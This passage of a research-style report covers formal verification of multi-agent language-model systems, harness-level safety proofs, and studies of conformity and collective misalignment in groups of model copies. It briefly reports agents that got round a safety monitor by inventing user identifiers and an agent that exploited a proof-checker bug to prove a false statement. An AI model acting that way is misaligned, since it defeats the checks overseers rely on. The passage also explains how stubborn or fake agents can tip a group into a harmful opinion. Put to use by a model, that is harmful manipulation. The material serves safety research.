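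The assumption can be relaxed a little. Kouvaros and colleagues point out that a model may count how many agents take an action, up to a fixed limit. For example, the alpha model's environment counts the robots on each square only up to three. A model could include the database's waiting list by counting to 100, although that model would be much larger. But no fixed limit is enough for a price that falls with every additional seller or a server that slows down with every additional request.

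## Do language-model agents meet the conditions of the theorems?

The neural network in the guarding game had eight hidden neurons and made one decision, whether to volunteer. A language-model agent writes free text, keeps notes and runs commands. A cutoff theorem applies to such agents only if one can describe them as copies of a template with few states and restricted communication. Most language-model agents don't fit that description, but the software around them often does.

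### How many states an agent has

A model's context is the text it can process at one time, a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. With L tokens and a vocabulary of V, there are V<sup>L</sup> possible contexts, so the agent has finitely many states. But even a short context of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10<sup>5,000</sup> states. For copies that test whether some other copy is in a given state, the cutoff is |Q| + 2, where |Q| is the number of states. A developer would have to check groups of up to 10<sup>5,000</sup> + 2 copies, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. A particular model may have a much smaller cutoff, but the theorem doesn't give it.

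External files can remove even this bound. Agents often keep documents outside the context and fetch them with tool calls, as Parakhin (2026) describes in *Token Coherence*. If those files can grow without limit, the agent has the power of a Turing machine, and safety is undecidable even for one copy. Real disks are finite, but Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, too many to check one by one when n is in the billions.

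Language-model agents fall outside the cutoff theorems for token rings because they pass text along with the token. Their huge number of states doesn't rule these theorems out, since the cutoffs hold even for templates with infinitely many states.

### When copies count as one template

Copies of an agent share weights but may differ in their prompts, memories and random sampling. Different memories don't violate the theorems' conditions, because a memory is part of a copy's local state. Random sampling doesn't violate them either, because a template may allow several moves from the same state.

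Copies with different prompts can still count as following one template, as the theorems require, if the prompts come from a fixed list. The template then begins with a step in which each copy picks a prompt, such as "tester" or "reviewer". A safety proof for this template covers every mix of roles. The same method works for copies with different weights, so the copies don't strictly need to share a model.

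Running identical copies of a model isn't sufficient to meet the theorems' conditions, because the copies' prompts can differ. If each prompt contains a unique name, such as "you are agent 17", the number of possible starting states grows with the number of copies, and the copies are no longer interchangeable. If exactly one copy gets the prompt "you are the coordinator", the system has a leader, and theorems about leaderless systems don't apply.

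### How agents communicate

Most features of agent systems correspond to something that makes checking hard in the formal models:

| Feature of the agent system | Formal counterpart | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass on free text | A token or message that carries data | The small ring no longer imitates the large one |
| Agents have names and write to each other | Identities or fixed neighbours | A row of copies can work as a computer |
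| One agent directs the others | A leader | The group can count exactly |
| All agents receive each update | Broadcast | The group can produce a leader, and liveness is undecidable |
| Agents lock shared files | A shared store with locks | The group can produce a leader |
| Agents see vote totals, prices or queue lengths | Moves that depend on exact numbers | A few copies can't stand in for many |

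Agent frameworks commonly send updates to all agents. In every framework that Parakhin instrumented, the orchestrating software put the whole new version of a shared document into the prompt of every agent that might need it whenever one agent changed the document. This is close to formal broadcast, except that agents receive the update at their next step rather than instantly.

A particular agent system with all six features may still be easy to check, but no theorem gives its developer a small cutoff in advance.

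### What can happen and what is likely

The cutoff theorems are about what can happen, however unlikely. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, unless the developer restricts sampling to the most likely ones. Without that restriction, a single copy can produce any command, including a request to delete the database. The same is true of any larger number of copies, so knowing that it can happen doesn't help the developer.

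The developer needs to know how likely the command is, and how that changes with the number of copies. The swarm methods of Lomuscio and Pirovano can handle probabilities, but they need a finite template with a known probability for every action. A researcher could estimate this template from a model's observed choices, but any proof would then apply to the estimate, not to the model itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found only one, ProbGuard, that checks agents with a probabilistic model. ProbGuard learns the model from recorded runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. Its developers did not evaluate it on more than one agent.

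### Verifying the harness instead of the model

One way to address these difficulties is to prove properties of the harness rather than the model. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's prompt, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Such a proof can assume that the model may choose any permitted action at any time.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The paper represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any value of a declared type "action", which has four kinds. The harness must read only files inside the agent's workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and stop after a set number of steps.

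Moon and Varshney first described a simplified harness and proved that it obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions. They then proved that each step of a more detailed model of the harness matches a step of the simplified one, so the detailed model obeys the rules too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked each path through the harness in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and compiled the verified code to Python. The proof covers every action the language model could choose, so a more capable or less honest language model can't invalidate it.

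Other projects also treat the model this way. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) models only the tool calls that the harness can intercept. *PerMIT* (2026) treats the model as an arbitrary function and protects an agent's stored memory, but only for a single user.

For groups of copies, this approach also solves the problem of the 10<sup>5,000</sup> states. If the model may take any permitted action, its context no longer matters, and the template needs only the states of the harness. An agent that writes to the database through a lock is again idle, waiting or writing, and the cutoff of seven copies applies.

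Every run of the real agents is also a run of this freer template, so a safety proof for the template also holds for the agents. Liveness can't be proved this way, because a model that may do anything may hold the lock forever. A timeout can prevent that. Parakhin's protocol, for example, takes back a lock after 30 seconds by default and discards the unfinished change. But in tests on slow cloud machines, where the model sometimes took more than 20 seconds to respond, locks expired before valid changes were complete.

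### A spending limit for any number of copies

Suppose any number of copies share a budget of $10,000. A copy can ask the harness to pay an amount a, and the harness then does the following without consulting the model:

1. It takes the lock.
2. It reads S, the total spent so far.
3. If S + a is more than $10,000, it refuses and releases the lock.
4. Otherwise, it records S + a as the new total.
5. It sends the payment and releases the lock.

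We can prove the limit with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual way for a finite proof to cover infinitely many runs. The invariant here is that the recorded total never exceeds $10,000 and the money sent never exceeds the recorded total. Both amounts start at zero. Only the holder of the lock can change the total, so the harness records in step 4 the same sum it checked in step 3. The harness sends money only after recording it, so no step can break the invariant. The proof doesn't depend on the number of copies, so it needs no cutoff.

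Without the lock, the harm grows with the number of copies. Suppose total spending is $9,900 and every copy checks that total before any copy records its own $100 payment. Ten copies would bring spending to $10,900, and 5,000 copies would bring it to $509,900.

The proof also has to cover requests that no sensible agent would make. If the message format allowed negative amounts, a copy could ask to "pay" −$5,000. No money would move, but the recorded total would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, and the copies could spend another $5,000. The attempted proof would fail here, and the developer would learn that the format must require positive amounts. The harness must also record each payment (step 4) before making it (step 5). If it paid first and crashed before recording the payment, later copies could spend the same money again.

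### Harms that break no rule

The spending limit still holds if 5,000 copies each pay $2 to the same fraudulent seller. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee because these depend on what a message means, not on which action sends it. Copies also break no rule of the harness if they fix prices in ordinary messages or all believe the same false report.

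The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the harness, so an agent with a second payment card isn't bound by the limit. If the agent is permitted to run any shell command, a proof about permitted actions guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney's proof also leaves out concurrency, so it doesn't cover copies that change the same data, as in the spending example.

The rules may be wrong. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal rules and proofs, and tested whether showing the harness code to the model that wrote the rules made a difference. In one case, the prepared rule template had no field for what the agent actually did. A model that could see the code left the nearest field empty, so the safety rule was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof still passed all three checks Moon and Varshney had designed to catch empty or undemanding rules.

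Permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with rules that require several capabilities at once. For example, if one agent can read customer records but not send anything, and another can post messages but not read the records, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera's algorithm starts with a group's capabilities, adds any others the rules make possible, and repeats until it finds no new ones. Of 900 recorded tool-using runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Combined capabilities are therefore common in ordinary tasks, though this figure doesn't measure how often they are harmful.

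Identical permissions don't add up in this way, because combining a set of capabilities with itself gives the same set. Spera's theorem therefore matters for copies with different roles or tools. Like German and Sistla's list of reachable states, his algorithm doesn't count how many copies have a capability. It can show that groups of any size are safe, but not how large a group must be to become unsafe.

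Parts of a harness can conflict as well. A feature that resends unconfirmed payments might pass its own tests, but combined with the spending limit, it could pay twice while the amount is recorded only once. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) connects such failures to "feature interaction", a long-studied problem in software engineering. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues more broadly that current evaluations focus on the wrong object when they certify individual models.

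### What researchers have verified so far

Several projects in 2026 checked how agents coordinate, all with small groups. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for 48 tasks with three to seven agents. A model checker then explored every order of events and every choice the protocol left to an agent, within limits on the length of message queues. When it found a fault, such as a deadlock in which agents wait for each other forever, the language model used the failing run to repair the protocol. All 48 protocols passed after at most four repairs, and each check took less than a minute.

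When the agents then carried out the tasks, 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols ended in a deadlock or an endless loop without progress, compared with 14.1% of runs with verified ones. Runs with verified protocols could still get stuck because the software controlled which locks and message channels an agent could use, but the order for using them was specified only in the prompt. Xia and colleagues attribute deadlocks under this control to agents that departed from the order. Their proof assumes that agents follow the protocol, an assumption that a proof about the harness doesn't need.

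Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studied what happens when shared data changes while a model is still writing. In one constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. Khan's model checks used two agents. Khan notes that any fault found with two agents can also occur in larger groups, but that finding none doesn't rule out faults in larger groups without a further proof. One check with three agents reached its ten-minute limit after exploring more than 150 million states.

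Khan also proved that locking the data while the model writes prevents this fault. These proofs allow the model to write any value, so they hold for random outputs too. Locking raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that instead checks for conflicts at the end cost about 8% more on one workload.

Parakhin checked a document-sharing protocol with three agents, which gave about 2,400 states. Parakhin believes it also works for ten but hasn't verified this. The main property is that two agents never have changes to the same document in progress at once, and this has a short proof for any number of agents. In the printed rules, every step that gives an agent the right to write, or uses that right, also takes it away from all the others. So if at most one agent has the right before a step, at most one has it afterwards.

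Another property that Parakhin reports as verified doesn't follow from the printed rules. The property is that an agent's step count and the version number of the document it last received differ by at most three. But the rules allow an agent to read the first version five times in a row, which makes the difference four. The checked model presumably contained a further restriction.

The review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that work on larger groups has barely begun. The two studies of multi-agent verification it covers each reduce the system to a single automaton, and the plans verified in the model-checking studies have only 5 to 30 actions. Static checks of fixed workflows can handle larger systems, with one tool checking graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but they don't cover plans an agent makes during a run. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier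 work that applies multi-agent model checking to the negotiation protocols of language-model agents, and instead checks individual messages during the run.

Dantas and colleagues consider translation from ordinary language into formal rules the main bottleneck. If a rule is mistranslated, a proof based on it doesn't prove what was intended. On one benchmark, GPT-4o produced planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

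Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing user identifiers. The study covered two small open-weight models and one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty. A later check found 11 relevant papers that their review had missed.

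### The dispute over proof-based safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader programme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification, or meets it with a high enough probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. Progress since then has been clearest for software. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the labour of writing formal specifications and proofs as a bottleneck, and Moon and Varshney automated much of that work for PocketFlow.

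Kang and Kim give a logical argument for relying on proof. No finite list of failed attacks shows that a system is safe, although one successful attack shows that it is unsafe. They prove that any AI system that searches for attacks and stops after a computable number of attempts will wrongly report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however well its developers trained it.

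Kang and Kim point out that the lack of a method for verifying all programs doesn't prevent a proof for a particular one, so the developer of a spending limit can choose a program simple enough to verify. Their point applies to other theorems that seem to count against proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for rulebooks that decide which AI agents' programs may run. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, sound verifier has limits that more computing power can't remove, because some cases contain more information than its formal system can capture.

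A more practical objection is that a proof shifts the risk to the tools and assumptions behind it. Kang and Kim list four things that can still go wrong: the proof checker may have a bug, the underlying mathematical theory may be inconsistent, the formal definition of safety may miss what people meant, or the deployed system may differ from the verified model. Lean's developers recently fixed three bugs that AI systems had found in the widely used proof checker, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement.

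The remaining disagreement is mostly about which harms one can define formally. Moon and Varshney argue that the most serious harms, such as stealing model weights or making irreversible payments, require an agent to take an identifiable action that a harness can block. Deception and manipulation involve no such action, so a proof about them would need a model of how people respond. The *Singapore Consensus* describes models of an AI system's effects on its environment as still hard to build. For a mass deployment, such a model would also have to predict the combined effect of thousands of permitted actions, such as every copy buying in the same market.

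## What changes when groups of identical language-model agents grow?

A proof about the harness can't show what thousands of copies will come to prefer as they exchange permitted messages. Researchers test this by letting copies of one model influence each other and recording what the group settles on. Three recent studies of how group size affects the outcome seem to conflict. In one, larger groups agree more predictably; in another, they lose the ability to agree; and in the third, they can stay stuck on an option they would normally reject.

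A group's critical size is the size at which its behaviour changes qualitatively. Researchers estimate it from runs or simulations, so they have no proof that covers every larger group, unlike with the emergence thresholds computed for robot swarms.

### Larger groups become more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play a naming game. Two randomly chosen copies each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy's prompt lists the words and scores from its last five meetings but doesn't mention that it belongs to a group. The study used four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

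With two words and a memory of five meetings, a copy can be in only 1,365 memory states. Running a model for every choice in a large group would have taken too much computation, so Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, stored the probabilities in a table and simulated the groups from it. The table is a small template of the kind the theorems require. According to a university statement by Quadir, the simulated groups ranged from two copies to a million.

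In their preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the simulations with live models in three cases: Phi-4 with "her" and "his", Phi-4 with "husband" and "wife", and Llama with "straight" and "gay". The results agreed closely, although each live figure came from only 50 runs for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, compared with 1,000 simulated runs. They also compared the extracted probabilities with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 states, for one Phi-4 word pair and a memory of three meetings. Four states differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as expected by chance. The three whole-group comparisons did not include GPT-4o or Qwen, and the results for groups of thousands come only from extracted probabilities.

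In groups of 24, interaction could amplify the copies' initial preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. The direction depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", copies of all four models started with nearly the same preferences, but Qwen and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his".

Larger groups were more consistent. With "White" and "African", GPT-4o copies had no initial preference, but their groups increasingly settled on "African":

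| Copies | Share of agreeing groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a critical size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In another case, a single Llama copy preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues checked this case and two others with live models.

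As Llama groups grew, they increasingly failed to agree on one word when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

### The mean-field limit

Luck matters more in a small group. If three copies happen to choose the same word in their first few meetings, it soon fills their memories. In a group of 1,000, early coincidences in different pairs mostly cancel out, and the models' systematic tendencies determine the outcome.

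Flint and colleagues describe this with the mean-field limit, the equations for an infinitely large group. Let x<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of copies in memory state k, and let P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) be the probability that a copy in state i moves to state k when it meets a copy in state j. Then

dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j).

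Each meeting rewrites a copy's memory, so the first term removes the copies that were in state k and the double sum adds those that end up there. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting fractions always lead to the same outcome. Sufficiently large groups in the naming game all choose the same word because they all start with empty memories.

The word a group settles on might depend on how it starts. To test this, Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small disturbance to full agreement would grow or die out. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the disturbance dies out whichever word the copies agree on. A thousand copies starting afresh always settle on "African", but if they all started with "White", they would tend to keep using it. For Llama with the same words, agreement on "White" is unstable, so even a few deviations can lead the group away from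 it.

### A statistical counterpart of a cutoff

The mean-field limit can act much like a cutoff. Once a group is so large that chance matters little, adding more copies rarely changes the outcome.

Whether a group is large enough depends on the size of its random fluctuations. Suppose each copy independently picks one of two options by tossing a coin. In a group of 100, the share that picks the first option typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. In a group of 10,000, it differs by about half a point. The typical difference is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of copies, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many copies.

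This guarantee is weaker than a cutoff because it holds with high probability rather than always, and usually only for a limited time. It also describes fractions of the group, so it can't rule out a single copy in 5,000 deleting a database. It also can't rule out a few copies changing the whole group, as a few molecules did in Lathrop and colleagues' chemical system.

The 1/√N rule also requires that the copies not share errors that would fail to average out. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested this with formulas fitted to a DeepSeek model's decisions about work and spending in a simulated economy. He gave simulated groups a distorted economic signal and measured how far their average behaviour was from what one would predict from the undistorted signal. The result depended on who shared the distortion:

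- When all copies saw the same signal, the error shrank as 1/√N.
- When each community saw its own distorted version, adding copies to the communities didn't help. The error shrank only as the number of communities grew.
- When each copy saw its own distorted version, the error in spending kept shrinking, but the error in work levelled off at 0.018 for groups of 100 to 3,200.

The last difference arises because the work response is strongly curved, so an overestimate and an equally large underestimate change the decision by different amounts and don't cancel out. Itkin repeated the experiment with 13 sets of decisions from models by five developers, and the result for communities held in 12 of them. By this reasoning, if 5,000 copies belong to five communities that each read a different summary of events, N in the 1/√N rule should be closer to five than to 5,000.

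Itkin also shows that the system can amplify small errors over time. This happens near a tipping point, where a few copies can determine which way the whole group goes.

### Conformity against a group's own preference

Agents in the naming game always start with empty memories. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead varied the share of copies that started with each of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen copy received a list of all the others' opinions and chose which of the two it supported. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from "open borders" and "closed borders" to "cats" and "dogs". Most groups had 50 copies.

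Groups of Gemma 3 27B copies that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 45 of the 50 copies started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. With less lopsided starts, some groups went one way and some the other. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma groups always ended up favouring renewable energy, regardless of the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B copies always returned to the same side of the gender pair, however they started.

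To explain this, the researchers measured how a copy's choice depends on what it sees. They describe the group's opinion by m, the number of supporters of opinion A minus the number of supporters of B, divided by the number of copies. It runs from −1, when all support B, to 1, when all support A. For almost all combinations of model and opinion pair, the following formula closely matched the probability that a copy chooses A:

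P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly a copy follows the majority. At β = 0, a copy ignores the others and chooses at random. The bias h is positive if the copies favour A and negative if they favour B.

For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.1, a copy chooses A with a probability of about 60% if the other copies are evenly split, but only about 6% if 90% of them support B. The copy is still biased towards A, but the majority's influence outweighs that bias.

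### When a group can get stuck

A metastable state lasts very long even though another state is favoured. In this model, a group is in such a state if it favours A but nearly all its copies support B and keep each other supporting it. One can calculate when this is possible in a large group.

Count each supporter of A as 1 and each supporter of B as −1. When a copy updates, its new opinion has an average value of 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group's opinion therefore stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, when

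m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If we graph the two sides of this equation, we get a straight line and an S-shaped curve, and the equation holds where they cross. If β is 1 or less, they cross only once, so the group always returns to the same state. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable states, one with a majority for A and the other for B. The middle one is a tipping point, and groups on either side move away from it.

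Now let the bias towards A increase from zero. The curve shifts, and the stable state with a majority for B moves towards the tipping point. The two eventually merge and disappear, leaving only the state that favours A. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line, so both have the same slope. The line has slope 1 and the curve has slope β(1 − tanh<sup>2</sup>[β(m + h)]). Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at this point, we get

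β(1 − m<sup>2</sup>) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value of m back into the original equation gives the critical bias:

h<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the critical bias is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A large group with β = 2 can get stuck on the option it disfavours if its bias is smaller than this, but not if it is larger.

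The critical bias rises with the majority force. The last column below translates it into how often a copy with that bias picks its favoured option when the others are evenly split:

| Majority force β | Critical bias | Chance of picking the favoured option in an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

A strong preference when the group is evenly divided therefore offers little protection if the copies also conform strongly. With β = 4, copies that choose A 98% of the time in an even split can still get stuck on B.

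De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues calculated that more than 60% of their opinion pairs fall within this metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then tested the region's boundary with 20 random pairs for each model, starting ten groups per pair with 95% of the copies on the disfavoured side. Groups tended to stay on that side when their pair was inside the calculated region and to return to their preferred option when it was outside.

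The formula's two numbers, the majority force and the bias, were measured again in groups of 20 to 500, using three models and three opinion pairs. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A stronger majority force and a weaker bias both make it easier for a group to get stuck, so the tests with 50 copies may understate the problem for larger groups.

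### Tipping a group and then leaving

An attacker can push a group into a metastable state by adding agents that never change their opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 such stubborn agents to 50 copies of Gemma that favoured "gender self-identification". The copies switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", 225 stubborn agents also changed the group's opinion, but it reverted once they left.

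The copies in this experiment have no memory, so the only record of the attack is the list of opinions they show each other. Each copy sees a majority for the new opinion and adopts it, which preserves the majority for the next copy. The researchers call this a collective memory and demonstrated it by slowly raising and lowering the number of stubborn agents on each side. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before.

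The same equations give the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, a large group that supports A tips once there are about 28% as many stubborn supporters of B as regular copies, or about 14 for 50 regular copies and 1,400 for 5,000. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues observed tipping points that agreed well with the predictions, and in some cases less than 10% was enough.

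Swaying a large group takes a greater number of stubborn agents, but that doesn't fully protect the group, because each copy responds to the opinions it sees, not to how many agents hold them. A few agents that post often enough can look like many. An attacker who can write to a copy's prompt could also show it a made-up list of supporters.

### Why a small group recovers and a large one doesn't

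Random fluctuations can move a group out of a metastable state, but this becomes rarer as the group grows. With β = 2 and h = 0.1 again, the equation for m has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. At −0.93, more than 96% of the copies support B, although the group favours A. To escape this state, the group has to pass the tipping point at −0.20, where 40% of the copies support A.

This means about eight copies must support A at the same time in a group of 20, and about 2,000 in a group of 5,000. Each copy is unlikely to go against a large majority, and one that does soon switches back under the influence of the others. The chance that enough copies support A at once shrinks exponentially with the size of the group, so the average wait grows exponentially. In this example, every ten additional copies multiply the wait by about five.

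If a round is the time in which each copy updates once on average, the waits are roughly as follows:

| Copies | Average wait before escape | If each copy updates once a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 rounds | 7 hours |
| 50 | 50,000 rounds | 1 month |
| 100 | over 100 million rounds | about 2 centuries |

A developer who tested 20 copies for a day would probably see the group recover and might conclude that it corrects its own mistakes. But a group of 100 copies with the same model and prompt would in practice never recover.

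Larger groups are also less likely to get stuck by accident. Starting from an even split, a group with these values moves towards A unless chance carries m past the tipping point at −0.20. Random swings in m are typically about 1/√N, or 0.22 for 20 copies and 0.014 for 5,000, so a group of 20 could easily cross the tipping point by chance, but a group of 5,000 almost certainly wouldn't. A large group is therefore safer if it starts in a good state and nobody interferes, but harder to repair if an attacker or a bad starting position puts it in the wrong state.

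### Can a group become too large to agree?

An earlier study appears to have found the opposite, that large groups fail to agree at all. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the experiments in detail. News outlets covered the study in August 2026, when *Science Advances* published it as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

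The set-up is like the one above, but the two options are the meaningless letters "k" and "z". The researchers swapped the letters at random to remove any preference between them, so h is zero. They tested ten models. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached unanimity within ten rounds, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew.

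A weaker force matters because unanimity is harder to reach in a large group. When all the others agree, a copy still picks the other letter with probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so in a group of N copies, about N · e<sup>−2β</sup> disagree at any moment. The group often becomes unanimous by chance if this number is below one, which requires β to be greater than ½ ln N. This threshold is about 1.7 for 30 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. If β is lower, the average time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N.

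De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia define the critical size as the number of copies at which the majority force falls to this limit. Itkin repeated the measurement with a different set of models but used a lower limit, β = 1, below which a large group has no lasting majority at all. The two definitions give very different results:

| Model | Largest group that can readily become unanimous (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia) | Largest group that can keep a majority (Itkin) |
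|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | – | no limit found |
| GLM-5.2 | – | no limit found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | no limit found |

These numbers are rough. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia timed GPT-4 Turbo groups in only three runs of 500 copies and one of 1,000. They tested no group larger than 1,000, so they could give only a lower bound for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Itkin warns that his method overestimates the majority force in small groups and doesn't claim his exact values match theirs.

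For safety, the difference between the definitions matters more than the exact numbers. DeepSeek-chat had a majority force of about 1.9 at every size Itkin tested. By the unanimity criterion, its critical size would be only about 45, but a much larger group would still settle at about 97% agreement among its copies. A group that is "too large to agree" by this criterion could therefore still act almost as one, and if the shared choice were harmful, the remaining 3% would make little difference.

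### Why the majority force weakens in some groups

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether the models simply miscount long lists by giving each one a sequence of letters and asking which letter was more common. In nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (76%) and GPT-4 Turbo (75%), although it was far worse at following a majority. The researchers concluded that the effect comes from the social framing of the task and not just from poor counting.

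Itkin argues that the limit comes from how well a model reads the list. When he added the totals for each letter to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size, and its critical size disappeared. GPT-4o also did well at every size when he asked only which opinion was more common. He counts this second result as support for his explanation, but it also fits the other explanation, because it shows that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to. Most likely, the older models could count but often didn't when the prompt only asked them to choose.

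Either way, the limit depends on how a copy learns about the others. In the naming game, a copy sees five past meetings whether the group has ten members or 10,000, so growth doesn't make its task harder. In the list experiments, a copy in a group of 1,000 has to read 999 opinions. A website that displays vote totals would remove the difficulty of reading so many opinions, which was the only thing that kept large groups of some models from agreeing.

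Newer models also seem less limited by group size. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly, and their majority force didn't weaken as groups grew. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that the larger of two models in the same family usually had the stronger majority force. If this trend continues, capable models will agree in larger groups but also get stuck more easily, because the critical bias rises with the majority force.

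### How far the results apply to real agents

These experiments are much simpler than any real deployment. Each copy must pick one of two options and can't suggest a third, ask for evidence or decline to answer. In the conformity study, if a copy gave neither answer, the researchers discarded its reply and left its opinion unchanged. A deployed agent that refuses to endorse either opinion could therefore behave quite differently.

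The copies in both studies by De Marzo and his co-authors have no record of what they previously supported, so that choice can't make them less likely to switch. This may exaggerate conformity. Memory could help a group resist pressure, but it could also make a bad state last longer once the copies have chosen it. The copies in the naming game had memories and still reached agreements that contradicted their initial preferences. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which copies gave short reasons for their choices. New preferences still arose among neutral copies and grew stronger with group size, but the researchers say they need more tests to establish whether reversals occur too.

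The mean-field equations for the conformity study assume that each agent can see every other agent's opinion, which few real agents can do. Those for the naming game assume that any two copies are equally likely to meet. If agents mostly observe their neighbours or their own team, separate parts of a group might settle on different opinions, and the boundary calculated above would no longer apply.

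De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the original set-up had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals and rewards to make agreement easier. Dolan also describes a related experiment with a correct answer, in which models had to say which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when asked alone but began to give wrong answers when told a group had chosen the other line. This suggests that conformity isn't limited to questions without a correct answer, although the group in that experiment was only described in the prompt.

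Most of the models are old, and the conformity study switched off or minimised reasoning in the newer ones it tested, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model that reasons before answering might treat an opinion's popularity as weak evidence for it. Itkin's results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 don't settle this, because the options were meaningless letters, which left the models nothing to reason about except the others' choices.

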